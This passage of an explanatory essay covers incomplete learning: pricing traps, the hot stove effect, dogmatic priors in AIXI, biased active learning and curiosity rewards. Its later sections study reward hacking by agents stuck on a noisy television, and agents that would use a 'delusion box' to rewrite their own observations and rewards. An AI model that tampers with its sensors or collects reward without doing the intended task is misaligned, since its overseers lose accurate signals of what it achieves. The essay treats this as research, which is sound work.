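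If the true acceptance rate is 70%, the probability that refusals ever get two ahead is $(0.3/0.7)^2$, or about 18%. Nearly one seller in five therefore abandons a price that would have earned 40% more, and never discovers the mistake because the lower price produces no further evidence. A more patient seller, who values each payment at 99% of the one before, keeps the higher price until refusals lead by four, but still abandons it about 3% of the time.

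Economists call this incomplete learning. The agent's beliefs settle before it finds the truth because the actions it chooses no longer produce evidence that could change them. The seller hasn't reasoned badly. Loginova and Taylor (2006) explain in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* that learning can stay incomplete under the optimal policy because experiments have an opportunity cost.

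Rothschild's seller could choose only from a limited list of prices. In 1984 Andrew McLennan showed that the problem can persist when the seller may charge any price in a range, and in 1988 David Easley and Nicholas Kiefer extended the analysis to more general sets of actions. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in 1991 that the problem doesn't require randomness either. Even if demand at each price is perfectly predictable, the seller is guaranteed to eventually learn everything relevant only under strong conditions on the shape of the profit curve.

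The customers in these models don't care what the seller learns. Loginova and Taylor compare a seller who meets two similar customers in turn with one who meets the same customer twice. Each customer values the product at 1 with some unknown probability, and otherwise at a lower amount, say 0.54. If the seller considers every value of that probability equally likely, charging two separate customers 0.54 each earns 1.08. Charging 1 first earns only 0.50 on average from the first customer, but that customer's response helps the seller choose the second price, which raises the expected total to 1.10.

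A returning customer has a reason to hide how much he would pay. Accepting a price of 1 would invite the same price next time, so he may refuse it even if he is willing to pay it. The seller then usually does best with a first price that reveals nothing about his willingness to pay. In some equilibria she even charges less than the lowest amount he could be willing to pay, so that he won't refuse just to show that he wouldn't pay more. His refusal would give her useful information, but that information would be worth less to her than the sale.

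### A price that teaches nothing

*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) gives a clear worked example of incomplete learning. A seller offers a price $p$ to one customer after another and knows that one of two demand curves is correct. The probability of a sale is $1.4 - 0.9p$ on the steep curve and $0.8 - 0.3p$ on the shallow one. The curves cross at a price of 1, where both give a probability of one half, so under Bayes' rule neither a sale nor a refusal at that price changes the seller's belief about which curve is correct.

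The best price is about 0.78 if the steep curve is correct and 1.33 if the shallow one is. But a seller who gives the shallow curve a probability of 2/3 expects to earn most by charging exactly 1:

| Price | Revenue per customer, steep curve | Revenue per customer, shallow curve | Expected revenue at probability 2/3 for the shallow curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.544 | 0.441 | 0.475 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
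| 1.33 | 0.267 | 0.533 | 0.444 |

A myopic seller with this belief charges 1, learns nothing, and so keeps charging 1. It earns 0.50 per customer, whereas a seller who knew the curve would charge a different price and earn 0.544 or 0.533, depending on which curve is correct.

Sellers who start with other beliefs also drift towards that one. A seller who starts at even odds charges about 0.92, where the two curves give sale probabilities of 57.5% and 52.5%, so one refusal raises the probability of the shallow curve only from 0.50 to 0.53. As the belief approaches 2/3, the price approaches 1 and each customer's response is less informative.

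Harrison and colleagues prove that the seller's belief always settles somewhere, and that with straight-line demand curves it never crosses 2/3. The probability of the shallow curve, which starts at 0.5, can end only at 0 or at 2/3, and at 2/3 the seller is stuck. As in Ramsey's argument, the possible final beliefs must average out to the present one, so the chance of ending at 2/3 is three-quarters ($\tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.5$). If the shallow curve is correct, the seller can't become certain that it is wrong, so the seller always gets stuck. If the steep curve is correct, the seller gets stuck half the time.

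In 10,000 simulated runs from this starting point, the myopic seller's loss over the first 500 customers averaged what a fully informed seller earns from about 27 of them. The loss kept growing by roughly five customers' worth of profit per hundred. With a pair of S-shaped demand curves, the same rule lost only about four customers' worth in total. Under those curves, the seller's best price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as its belief passes 0.54, skipping the uninformative price of 0.95. This seller cares no more about learning than the first, but the shape of its demand curves keeps its sales informative. Harrison and colleagues tried several other families of curves and found that traps were "the rule rather than the exception".

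The myopic seller's ignorance is a by-product of charging 1, the price that looks most profitable. It would charge the same if somebody promised to tell it the correct curve tomorrow. A far-sighted seller would compare the cost of a test with its benefit. At the stuck belief, charging 0.50 instead of 1 costs 0.125 per customer in expected revenue, while knowing the correct curve would be worth 0.037 per customer from then on. If ten customers at the low price were enough to reveal the correct curve, the test would pay for itself after about 34 more customers.

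A seller who heavily discounts the future may still decline to run a test. Smaller tests don't solve this, because halving the distance between the test price and 1 cuts both the expected loss and the information gained to about a quarter. This helps explain why McLennan's seller could get stuck despite being able to choose any price in a range.

### Repairing the seller's rule

The simplest fix is to ban prices close to the uninformative one. Harrison and colleagues prove that the total loss then stays below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive. When they banned prices within 0.2 of 1, the loss levelled off at about seven customers' worth of profit. This ban sacrifices little profit because both of the best prices, 0.78 and 1.33, remain available. A narrower ban of 0.05 allowed prices from which the seller learned very little, and the loss levelled off at about 40 customers' worth.

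In their other repair, the seller charges whatever price looks best until its belief comes near 2/3, then switches to a test price. When the test price was 0.50 and was used whenever the belief was within 0.3 of 2/3, the loss over 2,000 customers was 4.1, compared with 144 for a test price of 1. The seller therefore has to choose a test whose result depends on which curve is correct, because just departing from the usual price isn't enough.

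Both repairs require the seller to know which price is uninformative, and it can work that out only if it already has the two candidate curves. *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2014) studies a seller that knows only that demand is a straight line plus random variation. A common rule is to fit the line to past sales, charge the best price for that line, and repeat. In 1976, two researchers argued from simulations that a rule of this kind would work for tasks such as adjusting the dose of a drug, but Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed in 1982 that its estimates may never reach the true values. If the prices charged are too close together, the data show the level of demand near those prices but leave the slope of the line uncertain.

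Keskin and Zeevi give conditions under which a modified rule does as well as any rule can. Even so, with $T$ customers the smallest achievable loss grows like $\sqrt{T}$, so a hundred times as many customers means ten times the loss. If the seller already knows average demand at its usual price, the loss grows only like $\log T$. Banks often have this advantage because they tend to keep the interest rate on a loan product fixed for long periods, so they know demand at that rate very well. But they seldom experiment with other rates, so they may know little about demand at those rates.

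### The hot stove effect

Anyone who repeats what went well and drops what went badly tends to underrate what they dropped. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's observation that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either.

Suppose an option pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, so its true average is 0. A learner tries it once, tries it again only if the first result was good, and estimates the option's value by averaging the results.

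| First result | Second result | Probability | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1/4 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| −1 | not tried | 1/2 | −1 |

The average estimate is −0.25. A learner that starts with a lucky result gathers more evidence, which tends to correct its optimism, but one that starts with an unlucky result gathers no more, so its pessimism lasts. If the alternative were a certain payment of 0, an observer would see half the learners avoiding the gamble and might conclude that they dislike risk, when they have only had one bad result.

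Denrell and March argue that such learning can explain why people and organisations appear averse to risk and change. They also find that the bias weakens when the learner adapts more slowly, less precisely or with a less reliable memory. But a learner who is slow to drop a good option after bad luck is also slow to drop a bad one.

The bias doesn't require complete avoidance. In Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, a learner draws two results from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their average is positive it draws ten more, and if it is negative it draws one more. The final estimates average −0.141, and 58.7% of them are below zero. An initial average of +1 shrinks to 1/6 on average once ten more draws dilute it, while an initial average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. In general,

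$$\text{expected estimate} = \text{true mean} + \operatorname{Cov}(\text{first average},\ \text{weight it keeps}),$$

where the weight is the first sample's share of all the draws. Good first results lead to more draws and so keep less weight, which makes the covariance negative. A learner who investigated bad results more thoroughly than good ones would have the opposite bias. As long as the learner keeps drawing, the bias fades, whereas a learner who avoids the option altogether never corrects it.

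Bayesian learners avoid part of this problem. Denrell proves that their beliefs are right on average, because they account for how little evidence they have. But most of them can still end up too pessimistic. In one of his simulations, the options were as likely to be good as bad, yet 57.7% of Bayesian learners finished with a negative belief. Fewer learners finished with a positive belief, but their beliefs were stronger because they had gathered more evidence, and this balanced the average.

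The psychologists Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning tested people for a bias of this sort in 2010. Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in a game for money. At first, they generally underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were. Participants who found out what a stranger had done only if they trusted that stranger stayed cynical, while those who always found out became less cynical. Selective feedback therefore preserved a mistaken belief in this experiment but did not create it. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, covers mistrust and risk aversion as two patterns that the effect can explain.

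The same reasoning applies to groups. Denrell notes that if shoppers avoid products with poor reviews and review only what they buy, poor ratings will outlast good ones. An employer who hires fewer graduates from a university after a few disappointments may keep underrating that university. The same problem arises in automated hiring and policing systems.

### When the truth is not on the list

The seller considered two possible demand curves, one of which was correct. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) study agents that may not have considered the correct possibility at all. Their agent has beliefs about what causes what, chooses the action with the highest expected value, including the value of what it might learn, and revises its beliefs when the results surprise it. They call a belief and an action a steady state if the action is best given the belief and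 the action's results never change the belief.

One example is an imaginary tribe that prays before dawn every day because it is certain that the sun wouldn't rise otherwise. A single missed morning would refute the belief, but the belief gives the tribe a strong reason never to miss one. In another example, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras, and local people start breeding cobras to collect it. His belief that the bounty would reduce the number of cobras was as wrong as the tribe's, but it happened to lead him to the one action that could expose the mistake, so he learned by luck, as the seller with the S-shaped curves did.

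Halpern and colleagues prove that an agent always reaches a steady state if chance plays no part in the results and the agent is willing to consider the true model once the evidence rules out the others. This is because every surprise eliminates at least one model, and there are only finitely many. But the tribe is also in a steady state, so reaching one does not show that the agent is right.

When chance does affect the outcomes, the agent may never settle on one action. Suppose it is sure that one of two actions succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. In fact both succeed 50% of the time. Whenever the agent concentrates on one action, it comes to believe that it has picked the worse one, so it switches. The same thing happens with the other action, and the agent keeps switching back and forth forever. Chance can also lead an agent to keep giving up reward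 by choosing an action that it wrongly expects to be informative.

An agent might protect itself by allowing that it may have missed something. Halpern and colleagues add a term for the value of a discovery that the agent can't describe in advance. The term affects the agent's choice only when the options it understands give low rewards, so an agent that gets acceptable rewards despite its mistake would still have little reason to look further.

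### Priors that deter exploration for ever

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an agent can stop learning too early even if, unlike the tribe, it gives the truth a probability above zero. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI gives some initial probability to every environment that a computer program could describe, updates by Bayes' rule, and maximises expected discounted reward. No computer could run it exactly, but theorists use it to study what a perfect Bayesian agent would do.

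Take any routine that a computer could follow, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior that gives most of its weight to a world they call hell. Hell looks completely normal as long as the agent keeps to the routine, but pays 0 for ever after the first departure. For a small number $\varepsilon$, the weight on hell is $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, and the rest is on an ordinary open-minded mixture of environments. A departure earns nothing in hell and at most 1 elsewhere, so

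$$\text{value of departing} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\times 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\times 1 \;<\; \varepsilon.$$

The agent therefore keeps to the routine whenever it expects the routine to earn more than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it gives hell a probability of about 91% and keeps to any routine it expects to earn more than 0.1. Its experience never lowers that probability, because hell and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations for an agent that stays on the routine. The price of 1 was uninformative in the same way, but here any routine can be the uninformative action.

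The agent can end up doing worse than chance. Suppose it earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and its routine gets only every third digit right. It will go on earning 1/3 per digit, even though random guessing would earn 1/2 on average. Myopia would help here, although it kept the seller ignorant. An agent that cares only about the next reward would predict well in this task because, as Leike and Hutter put it, "no threat of hell can deter it".

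Even with a dogmatic prior, AIXI's estimate of how much reward its own policy brings converges to the truth. But it may never learn how much reward other policies would have brought.

Leike and Hutter agree that such a prior is unnatural, but no accepted test excludes it. One proposal is to allow only priors that are simple to describe relative to a standard one, but choosing the standard raises the same problem. The effect isn't limited to AIXI. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to a wider range of Bayesian agents by pairing every environment with a much more probable version that punishes departures from a given policy. Leike and Hutter point to one important exception. In environments where the agent can always get from any state to any other, and where it looks further ahead as time passes, the prior can't permanently stop it from exploring, because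 no mistake is permanent.

### The danger of guaranteed learning

The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than it calculates is best. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the problem of the dogmatic prior and suggests Thompson sampling as a solution. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Because the probability of the correct hypothesis never falls to zero, the agent keeps returning to it, and its average performance eventually approaches the best possible.

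Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that are guaranteed to approach optimal performance eventually in every environment a computer program could describe. They show that such an agent must keep trying everything, in every situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it tried some action a thousand times and then stopped for good. In some environment, the next attempt would have brought the highest reward forever. That environment fits everything the agent has seen, and the guarantee must hold there too.

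One of the things the agent tries may destroy it. If each attempt at some course of action carries at least a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%, and the chance of surviving endless attempts is zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to bring about its own destruction. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that can act freely in the real world can nearly always find a way to destroy itself. The proof assumes that the true environment doesn't offer near-maximal rewards forever.

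The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it only requires the agent to do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. An agent in an inescapable trap meets it by doing as well as it can inside the trap. Leike and Hutter had already raised this concern about BayesExp, which has a guarantee of this type. To meet it, BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that, according to its own beliefs, are very likely to be dangerous or reduce its reward.

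Stopping early can be sensible. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, though there is an even chance that the change never comes. The agent gives each day's reward 0.9 times the weight of the previous day's. Trying the uncertain action on the first day is worthwhile, because there is a one-in-four chance that it already gives 1. But if the agent tries it on day 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give 1 falls below 1%. One more attempt is then worth at most 0.455, less than the 0.5 from the safe action, so the agent never tries again. If the change comes on day 5,000, the agent will get only half the reward it could have had from then on.

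These results concern agents with a guarantee that covers every computable environment, so they don't show that every curious agent will meet with disaster. They also don't establish when the disaster would happen. A designer who can rule out some environments in advance, or who accepts a small chance of permanent error, can use a more cautious agent.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, called Mentee, that never explores on its own. When it expects to learn enough from watching a mentor, measured by how far its beliefs would probably shift, it hands over control. It defers less and less as it learns, and they prove that in the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor. In a simple simulated environment with permanent traps and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and agents with a stronger long-run guarantee. Mentee is only as safe as its mentor, and it may never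 discover a better course of action that no mentor would try.

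## Agents that choose their data or are rewarded for learning

The seller stuck at a price of 1 was trying to make money and learned only along the way. Other systems are built solely to learn. In active learning, a branch of machine learning, a program has a large collection of unlabelled examples and chooses which ones to have labelled, with a cost for each label. The examples might be descriptions of molecules, and each label might be a laboratory result showing whether a molecule binds to a drug target. Such a learner has a strong incentive to choose informative labels, but it can still settle on a wrong rule.

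### Choosing which labels to buy

Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes the usual way to choose which examples to label. The learner requests labels for a few random examples and fits a rule to them. It then requests the label of the example that the rule classifies with the least confidence, usually the one closest to the boundary between the classes. It refits the rule and repeats. Researchers call this uncertainty sampling.

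Choosing which examples to label can greatly reduce the number of labels a learner needs. Suppose the examples are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all those above some unknown threshold are positive. After $n$ random examples are labeled, the threshold lies between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one, a gap that averages $2/(n+2)$. A learner that always requests the label at the middle of the gap halves it each time.

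| Labels bought | Average gap, random labels | Gap, middle label each time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.00098 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.00000095 |

The learner's error shrinks as the gap shrinks. Dasgupta estimates that a task requiring a million random labels would require about 20 well-chosen ones.

### Measuring what an answer will teach

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a general measure of how much an experiment can be expected to teach. According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, he meant it for experimenters whose purpose is simply to gain knowledge. Let $\theta$ be the unknown quantity, $x$ the question and $y$ the answer. The expected information gain is

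$$\text{EIG}(x) = H(\theta) - \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,H(\theta \mid y, x), \qquad H(\theta) = -\sum_\theta p(\theta)\log_2 p(\theta).$$

The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when the learner is certain and 1 when two possibilities are equally likely. In the tiger problem, the agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, and one signal leaves it with 0.61 bits whichever side the signal indicates, so listening once gains 0.39 bits of information.

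That first signal didn't raise the payoff of an agent with a single move left, so a gain in bits isn't the same as a gain in payoff. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) explains that the two are the same for a forecaster whose score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. By Good's theorem, that forecaster's expected gain is never negative.

The same quantity has a second form, which *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) describes as the uncertainty about the answer that knowing $\theta$ would remove:

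$$\text{EIG}(x) = H(y \mid x) - \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,H(y \mid \theta, x).$$

Uncertainty sampling uses only the first term. This is harmless when every answer is equally noisy, and statisticians sometimes choose experiments the same way, a method that *Optimal experimental design* (2024) calls maximum entropy sampling. But if a coin toss decides an example's label, the label is uncertain by 1 bit even to someone who knows $\theta$, so the expected information gain is zero. A learner that used only the first term would rate this example as highly as any other.

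David MacKay derived several such measures for learning machines in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992). They differ in what the learner is meant to gain information about. All of them assume that the right answer is among the hypotheses, which he warned "may prove to be their main weakness".

### A region the learner never asks about

*Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives an example of how a learner can go wrong when none of its rules fits perfectly. The data lie along a line in four groups, which hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the examples from left to right. The first group is negative, the second and fourth are positive, and the third is negative in its left half and positive in its right half. The learner must choose one threshold and call everything to the right of it positive. The best threshold is between the first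 two groups, which mislabels only the left half of the third group, or 2.5% of all the examples.

If the learner starts with ten random labels, there is a 35% chance that they all come from the two large groups. It then puts its threshold about halfway between them, inside the third group, and requests labels for the examples nearby. These labels change from negative to positive, so the threshold settles there. The learner never requests labels from the second group, which is further to the left, because it confidently classifies everything there as negative. Its final rule gets that whole group wrong, an error of 5%, and further labels chosen this way will not correct it. A learner that chose examples to label at random would eventually find the better threshold.

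The learner gains nothing by ignoring the second group, and extra labels from that group would only improve the rule. Like the seller's ignorance, the gap in the learner's data is a by-product. It arises because the learner requests labels where it expects to learn most.

One fix is to judge certainty by all the rules consistent with the labels so far, rather than by the single best one. Dasgupta describes learners that do this and request a label whenever those rules disagree. After the same unlucky start, the threshold could still be anywhere between the two large groups, so the remaining rules disagree about the second group and the learner requests a label from it.

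Choosing which examples to label reduces the number of labels needed by less when even the best rule makes mistakes. If that rule has an error rate of $\nu$, the number of labels needed to get within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of that rate grows like $\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst cases, compared with $\nu/\varepsilon^2$ for randomly chosen examples. At an error rate of 2.5%, choosing well might reduce the number of labels by a factor of about forty, but halving $\varepsilon$ still quadruples it.

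Dasgupta and Hsu's own method sorts the examples into clusters, samples at random within each, and moves on from clusters whose labels are nearly all the same. They also point out a case where it does worse than random sampling. Suppose two clusters are the same size. In one, 5% of the labels differ from the rest, and further splitting would separate them out. The other is an even mixture that no splitting can sort. The method requests ten times as many labels from the second cluster, where there is nothing to learn.

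### Correcting for the choice

Another approach, which statisticians call importance weighting, is to let the learner choose examples freely and then adjust how much each one counts. An example that was four times as likely to be chosen as another counts a quarter as much. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford use this method in *Importance Weighted Active Learning* to build a consistent learner, meaning one that approaches the best available rule given enough labels.

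Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out weights for the common case in which the learner draws from a fixed pool and never draws the same example twice. With $N$ examples in the pool and $M$ labels to buy, the $m$-th example chosen gets the weight

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right),$$

where $q_m$ was its probability of being picked from those that remained. Suppose the learner buys 10 labels from a pool of 100. If the first example was four times as likely as average to be picked, its weight is 0.32, and if it was half as likely, its weight is 1.91. If the learner picks purely at random, every weight is 1.

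The correction works only if every example has some chance of being selected. If some examples have no chance, the estimated error leaves out any mistakes the rule makes on them. In the four-group example, it would leave out the full 5%, so the learner would conclude that its rule was perfect. Picking an example at random a small fraction of the time is enough to make the weights valid.

Unbiased estimates don't always produce a better model, however. When Farquhar and colleagues fitted a straight line to actively chosen data, the weights brought it close to the line they would have got by labelling the whole pool. When they trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, the weights removed the bias from the estimated error, but the network did slightly worse on new images. They found much the same pattern with images of clothing and with a more balanced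 set of digits.

Their explanation is that two biases had been cancelling out. An active learner picks unusually hard examples, so its error on them overstates its error on the population. A flexible network also partly memorises its training examples, which makes the same figure too low. Removing only the first bias therefore leaves the estimate too low. A straight-line model can't memorise much, so it benefits from the correction.

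This is a convenient accident and doesn't justify trusting skewed data. Farquhar and colleagues still recommend using the weights to evaluate a finished model, because memorisation no longer distorts the result at that stage. They also checked 15 highly cited papers on active learning with images; two mentioned the bias and none corrected it. Datasets often remain in use after the model that selected them has been replaced, so data labelled to suit one model may later be used to train another.

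### Curiosity and the noisy television

An active learner picks its examples from a list, but a robot has to go and find them, and it may have to act for a long time before it receives any reward. Designers therefore often add a reward for learning, which they call curiosity or intrinsic motivation. In the simplest version, the agent predicts what it will observe next and gets a larger reward the more wrong its prediction is.

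Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents never received the game's score, yet one version outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, a long run of hits leaves an increasingly complicated pattern that is harder to predict, so looking for surprises also earned points. The agents also avoided dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they already knew well.

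Rewarding an agent for surprise causes trouble when some outcomes stay unpredictable however much the agent learns. If the reward for an observation is $-\log_2$ of the probability the agent gave it, even an agent with a perfect model receives an average reward equal to the entropy of the outcome. A television that shows one of 1,024 equally likely images at random therefore gives such an agent 10 bits of reward at every change of channel, while a new room gives reward only until the agent has learned what is in it.

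Burda and colleagues tested this "noisy TV" in a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the furthest one. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the reward consistently given enough time.

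Unlike the hole in the active learner's data, the narrowing caused by watching the television comes with a higher reward. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive is therefore present, and agents in the maze pursued it. Because the images add nothing to the value of information, *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classes watching them as reward hacking, in which an agent collects its reward without doing what the designer wanted. The objective rewards anything the agent cannot predict, whatever the cause. Burda and colleagues note that a model too simple for its surroundings, or a sensor that shows too little of them, would produce the same lasting errors as real randomness.

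Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed prediction-error curiosity in 1991, soon suggested rewarding the agent instead for the fall in error after it updates its model. TV static then yields no reward on average, because practice doesn't improve the agent's predictions. The agent is drawn to inputs it is currently getting better at predicting. Other designers had the agent predict only the features of a scene that its own actions affect. This keeps a television across the room from distracting the agent, but *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that the method fails once the agent holds the remote control. *BAMDP Shaping* adds that even if a reward gives the agent no reason to watch a screen shuffling a few familiar images, it could still trap the agent in front of a screen that showed endless new ones.

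Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, still call robust exploration near such noise an open problem. Part of the difficulty is measuring progress from single observations, because a model whose prediction happened to be accurate before an update may seem to have got worse even though it has learned something. Their agent uses a second network to estimate the old model's average error, and is rewarded with the difference between that estimate and its current error. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, this reward is zero exactly when the agent has gained no information. In their tests, the agent explored more of a three-dimensional maze and scored higher in Atari games than earlier methods did.

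*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) instead subtracts a learned estimate of the error that will remain once training is complete. The estimate becomes useful early because learning how hard an outcome is to predict is easier than learning to predict the outcome itself. Bhaskara and Wang tested this in a small grid world that mixed learnable squares with random ones. They note that with so much noise, an agent rewarded for raw prediction error does no better than one that acts at random. The new reward produced a more accurate model than either raw prediction error or a reward for visiting unfamiliar squares.

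Bhaskara and Wang's estimate cannot distinguish true noise from a pattern too complex for the model, so the agent stops seeking out either. They regard this as a sensible use of limited capacity, but an agent with a small model may ignore a pattern that a larger model could have learned.

*Learning to See through Action* (2026), on robots, and *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), on agents built from language models, also describe a shift from rewarding error to rewarding progress.

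### The dark room

Rewarding an agent for avoiding surprise has the opposite defect. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that living things survive by keeping surprise low. Surprise is again the negative logarithm of the probability of what they sense, and free energy is an upper limit on surprise that is easier for an organism to work with. Critics asked why, in that case, animals don't find a dark, silent room and stay there.

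Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, present this debate as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston replies that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as on its sensations. A dark room has a low $H(s)$, the variability of sensations $s$, but an organism minimizes $H(s \mid m)$, its average surprise given its model $m$. Suppose an animal's model gives light a probability of 0.9 at any moment. Each moment of darkness then carries 3.3 bits of surprise and each moment of light only 0.15, so the animal leaves. An animal adapted to caves expects darkness and stays, as real cave animals do. Minimizing surprise therefore leads an agent to seek whatever it already expects, which makes its behavior dull only if it expects dull surroundings.

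Thornton objects that this explains too much, because almost any behaviour counts as reducing surprise if any model is allowed. He imagines four robots that film football matches, each minimising surprise but assigning probabilities in its own way. When a pink blob appears in the corner of the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view, and another does nothing because it finds blobs unsurprising. A third wanders off and ends up looking at a tartan flag, and the fourth recognises an elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that only one model has the lowest average surprise in a given environment, and that evolution selects it. Clark accepts that the dark room doesn't attract creatures like humans, but doubts that the principle accounts for every important feature of their minds.

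Friston's reply answers the original puzzle, but the animal's expectations now play the role that a liking for light and food would play in an ordinary theory. Those expectations must also persist despite contrary experience. An agent that learned them entirely from what it sensed would come to expect darkness after long enough in the dark, and would then have no reason to leave. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the liking explicit by giving the agent prior preferences about what it will sense.

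An agent could also leave the room without exploring, by going straight to a familiar, well-lit one. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* therefore treats the search for new experiences as a separate question.

### Seeking information about the world

The computer scientist Laurent Orseau designed agents that have no preferred sensations and no outside reward. These "knowledge-seeking" agents are idealisations like AIXI, but they maximise what they expect to learn over a set period. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) compares two versions. The earlier, entropy-seeking agent looks for observations to which it gives a low probability. The later, information-seeking agent, which Orseau and colleagues published in 2013, chooses actions by

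$$\sum_{\nu} w(\nu) \sum_{e} \nu(e)\,\log_2 \frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

$w(\nu)$ is the probability the agent assigns to being in environment $\nu$, $\nu(e)$ is the probability that this environment produces observation $e$ after the action, and $\xi(e)$ is the average of those probabilities over all the environments. The formula is Lindley's expected information gain, with the whole environment as the unknown.

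For example, an agent could be in a room with a screen, a switch and a blank wall. The agent knows that the screen shows one of two images at random. The switch either always lights a lamp or never does, with equal probability.

| Object | Entropy-seeking reward | Information-seeking reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random screen | 1 bit at every look | 0 |
| Untested switch | 1 bit once, then 0 | 1 bit once, then 0 |
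| Blank wall | 0 | 0 |

The entropy-seeking agent ends up at the screen, for the same reason as the curious agents in the maze. The information-seeking agent is attracted by disagreement among its hypotheses, so it tries the switch and then loses interest once every environment it still considers possible predicts the same result. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that the two agents are identical in worlds without randomness. Neither has to balance exploration against profit, so a profitable but uninformative price could not stop either from exploring.

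Its reward ignores how useful the information is and what the agent loses by getting it. Learning which of two pebbles is heavier earns 1 bit, the same as learning where the tiger is. With one move left in the tiger problem, an agent rewarded for learning the tiger's position would open a door at random, because that reveals where the tiger is, while listening gains only 0.39 bits. It would ignore the penalty of 100. However, such an agent would gain nothing by feeding its sensors signals it had written itself, since it would already know what they were.

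## When it pays to alter a sensor or a source of feedback

Most designers want an agent to do more than learn, and they usually let it judge its success by its sensor readings. The agent may then be able to raise its score by changing the readings instead of the world.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a device that makes this as easy as possible. Along with each ordinary action, the agent sends out a small program $d$ of its own choosing, which rewrites whatever the world sends back:

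$$o = d(o_e)$$

Here $o_e$ is the true observation and $o$ is what reaches the agent. The agent receives the true observation if $d$ changes nothing, but learns nothing from its observations if $d$ always returns the same one. Ring and Orseau call the device a delusion box and consider whether four idealised agents would use it.

| Agent | What it maximises | Would it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
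| Reinforcement learner | The reward that comes with each observation | Yes, to report the highest reward |
| Goal seeker | Reaching a goal early, judged by its observations | Yes, to show the goal as reached |
| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make observations predictable |
| Knowledge seeker | Observations it considered improbable | Not consistently |

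Suppose a reinforcement learner's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $p$ be the probability it assigns to the box existing. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least $p$, because a working box always gives a reward of 1. Let $r$ be the agent's average reward if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it. Leaving the box alone then gives an expected reward of at most $rp + (1-p)$, so the agent uses the box once $p$ exceeds $1/(2-r)$. An agent that averages 0.8 without the box would switch to it when about 83% sure that it exists, and the agent can become surer by exploring.

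The knowledge seeker is Orseau's earlier, entropy-seeking agent. It can predict the output of a program it wrote, so the real world usually attracts it more, unless the program can generate random output. A box with a good random-number generator would attract this agent because the output is unpredictable, as it is with a noisy television.

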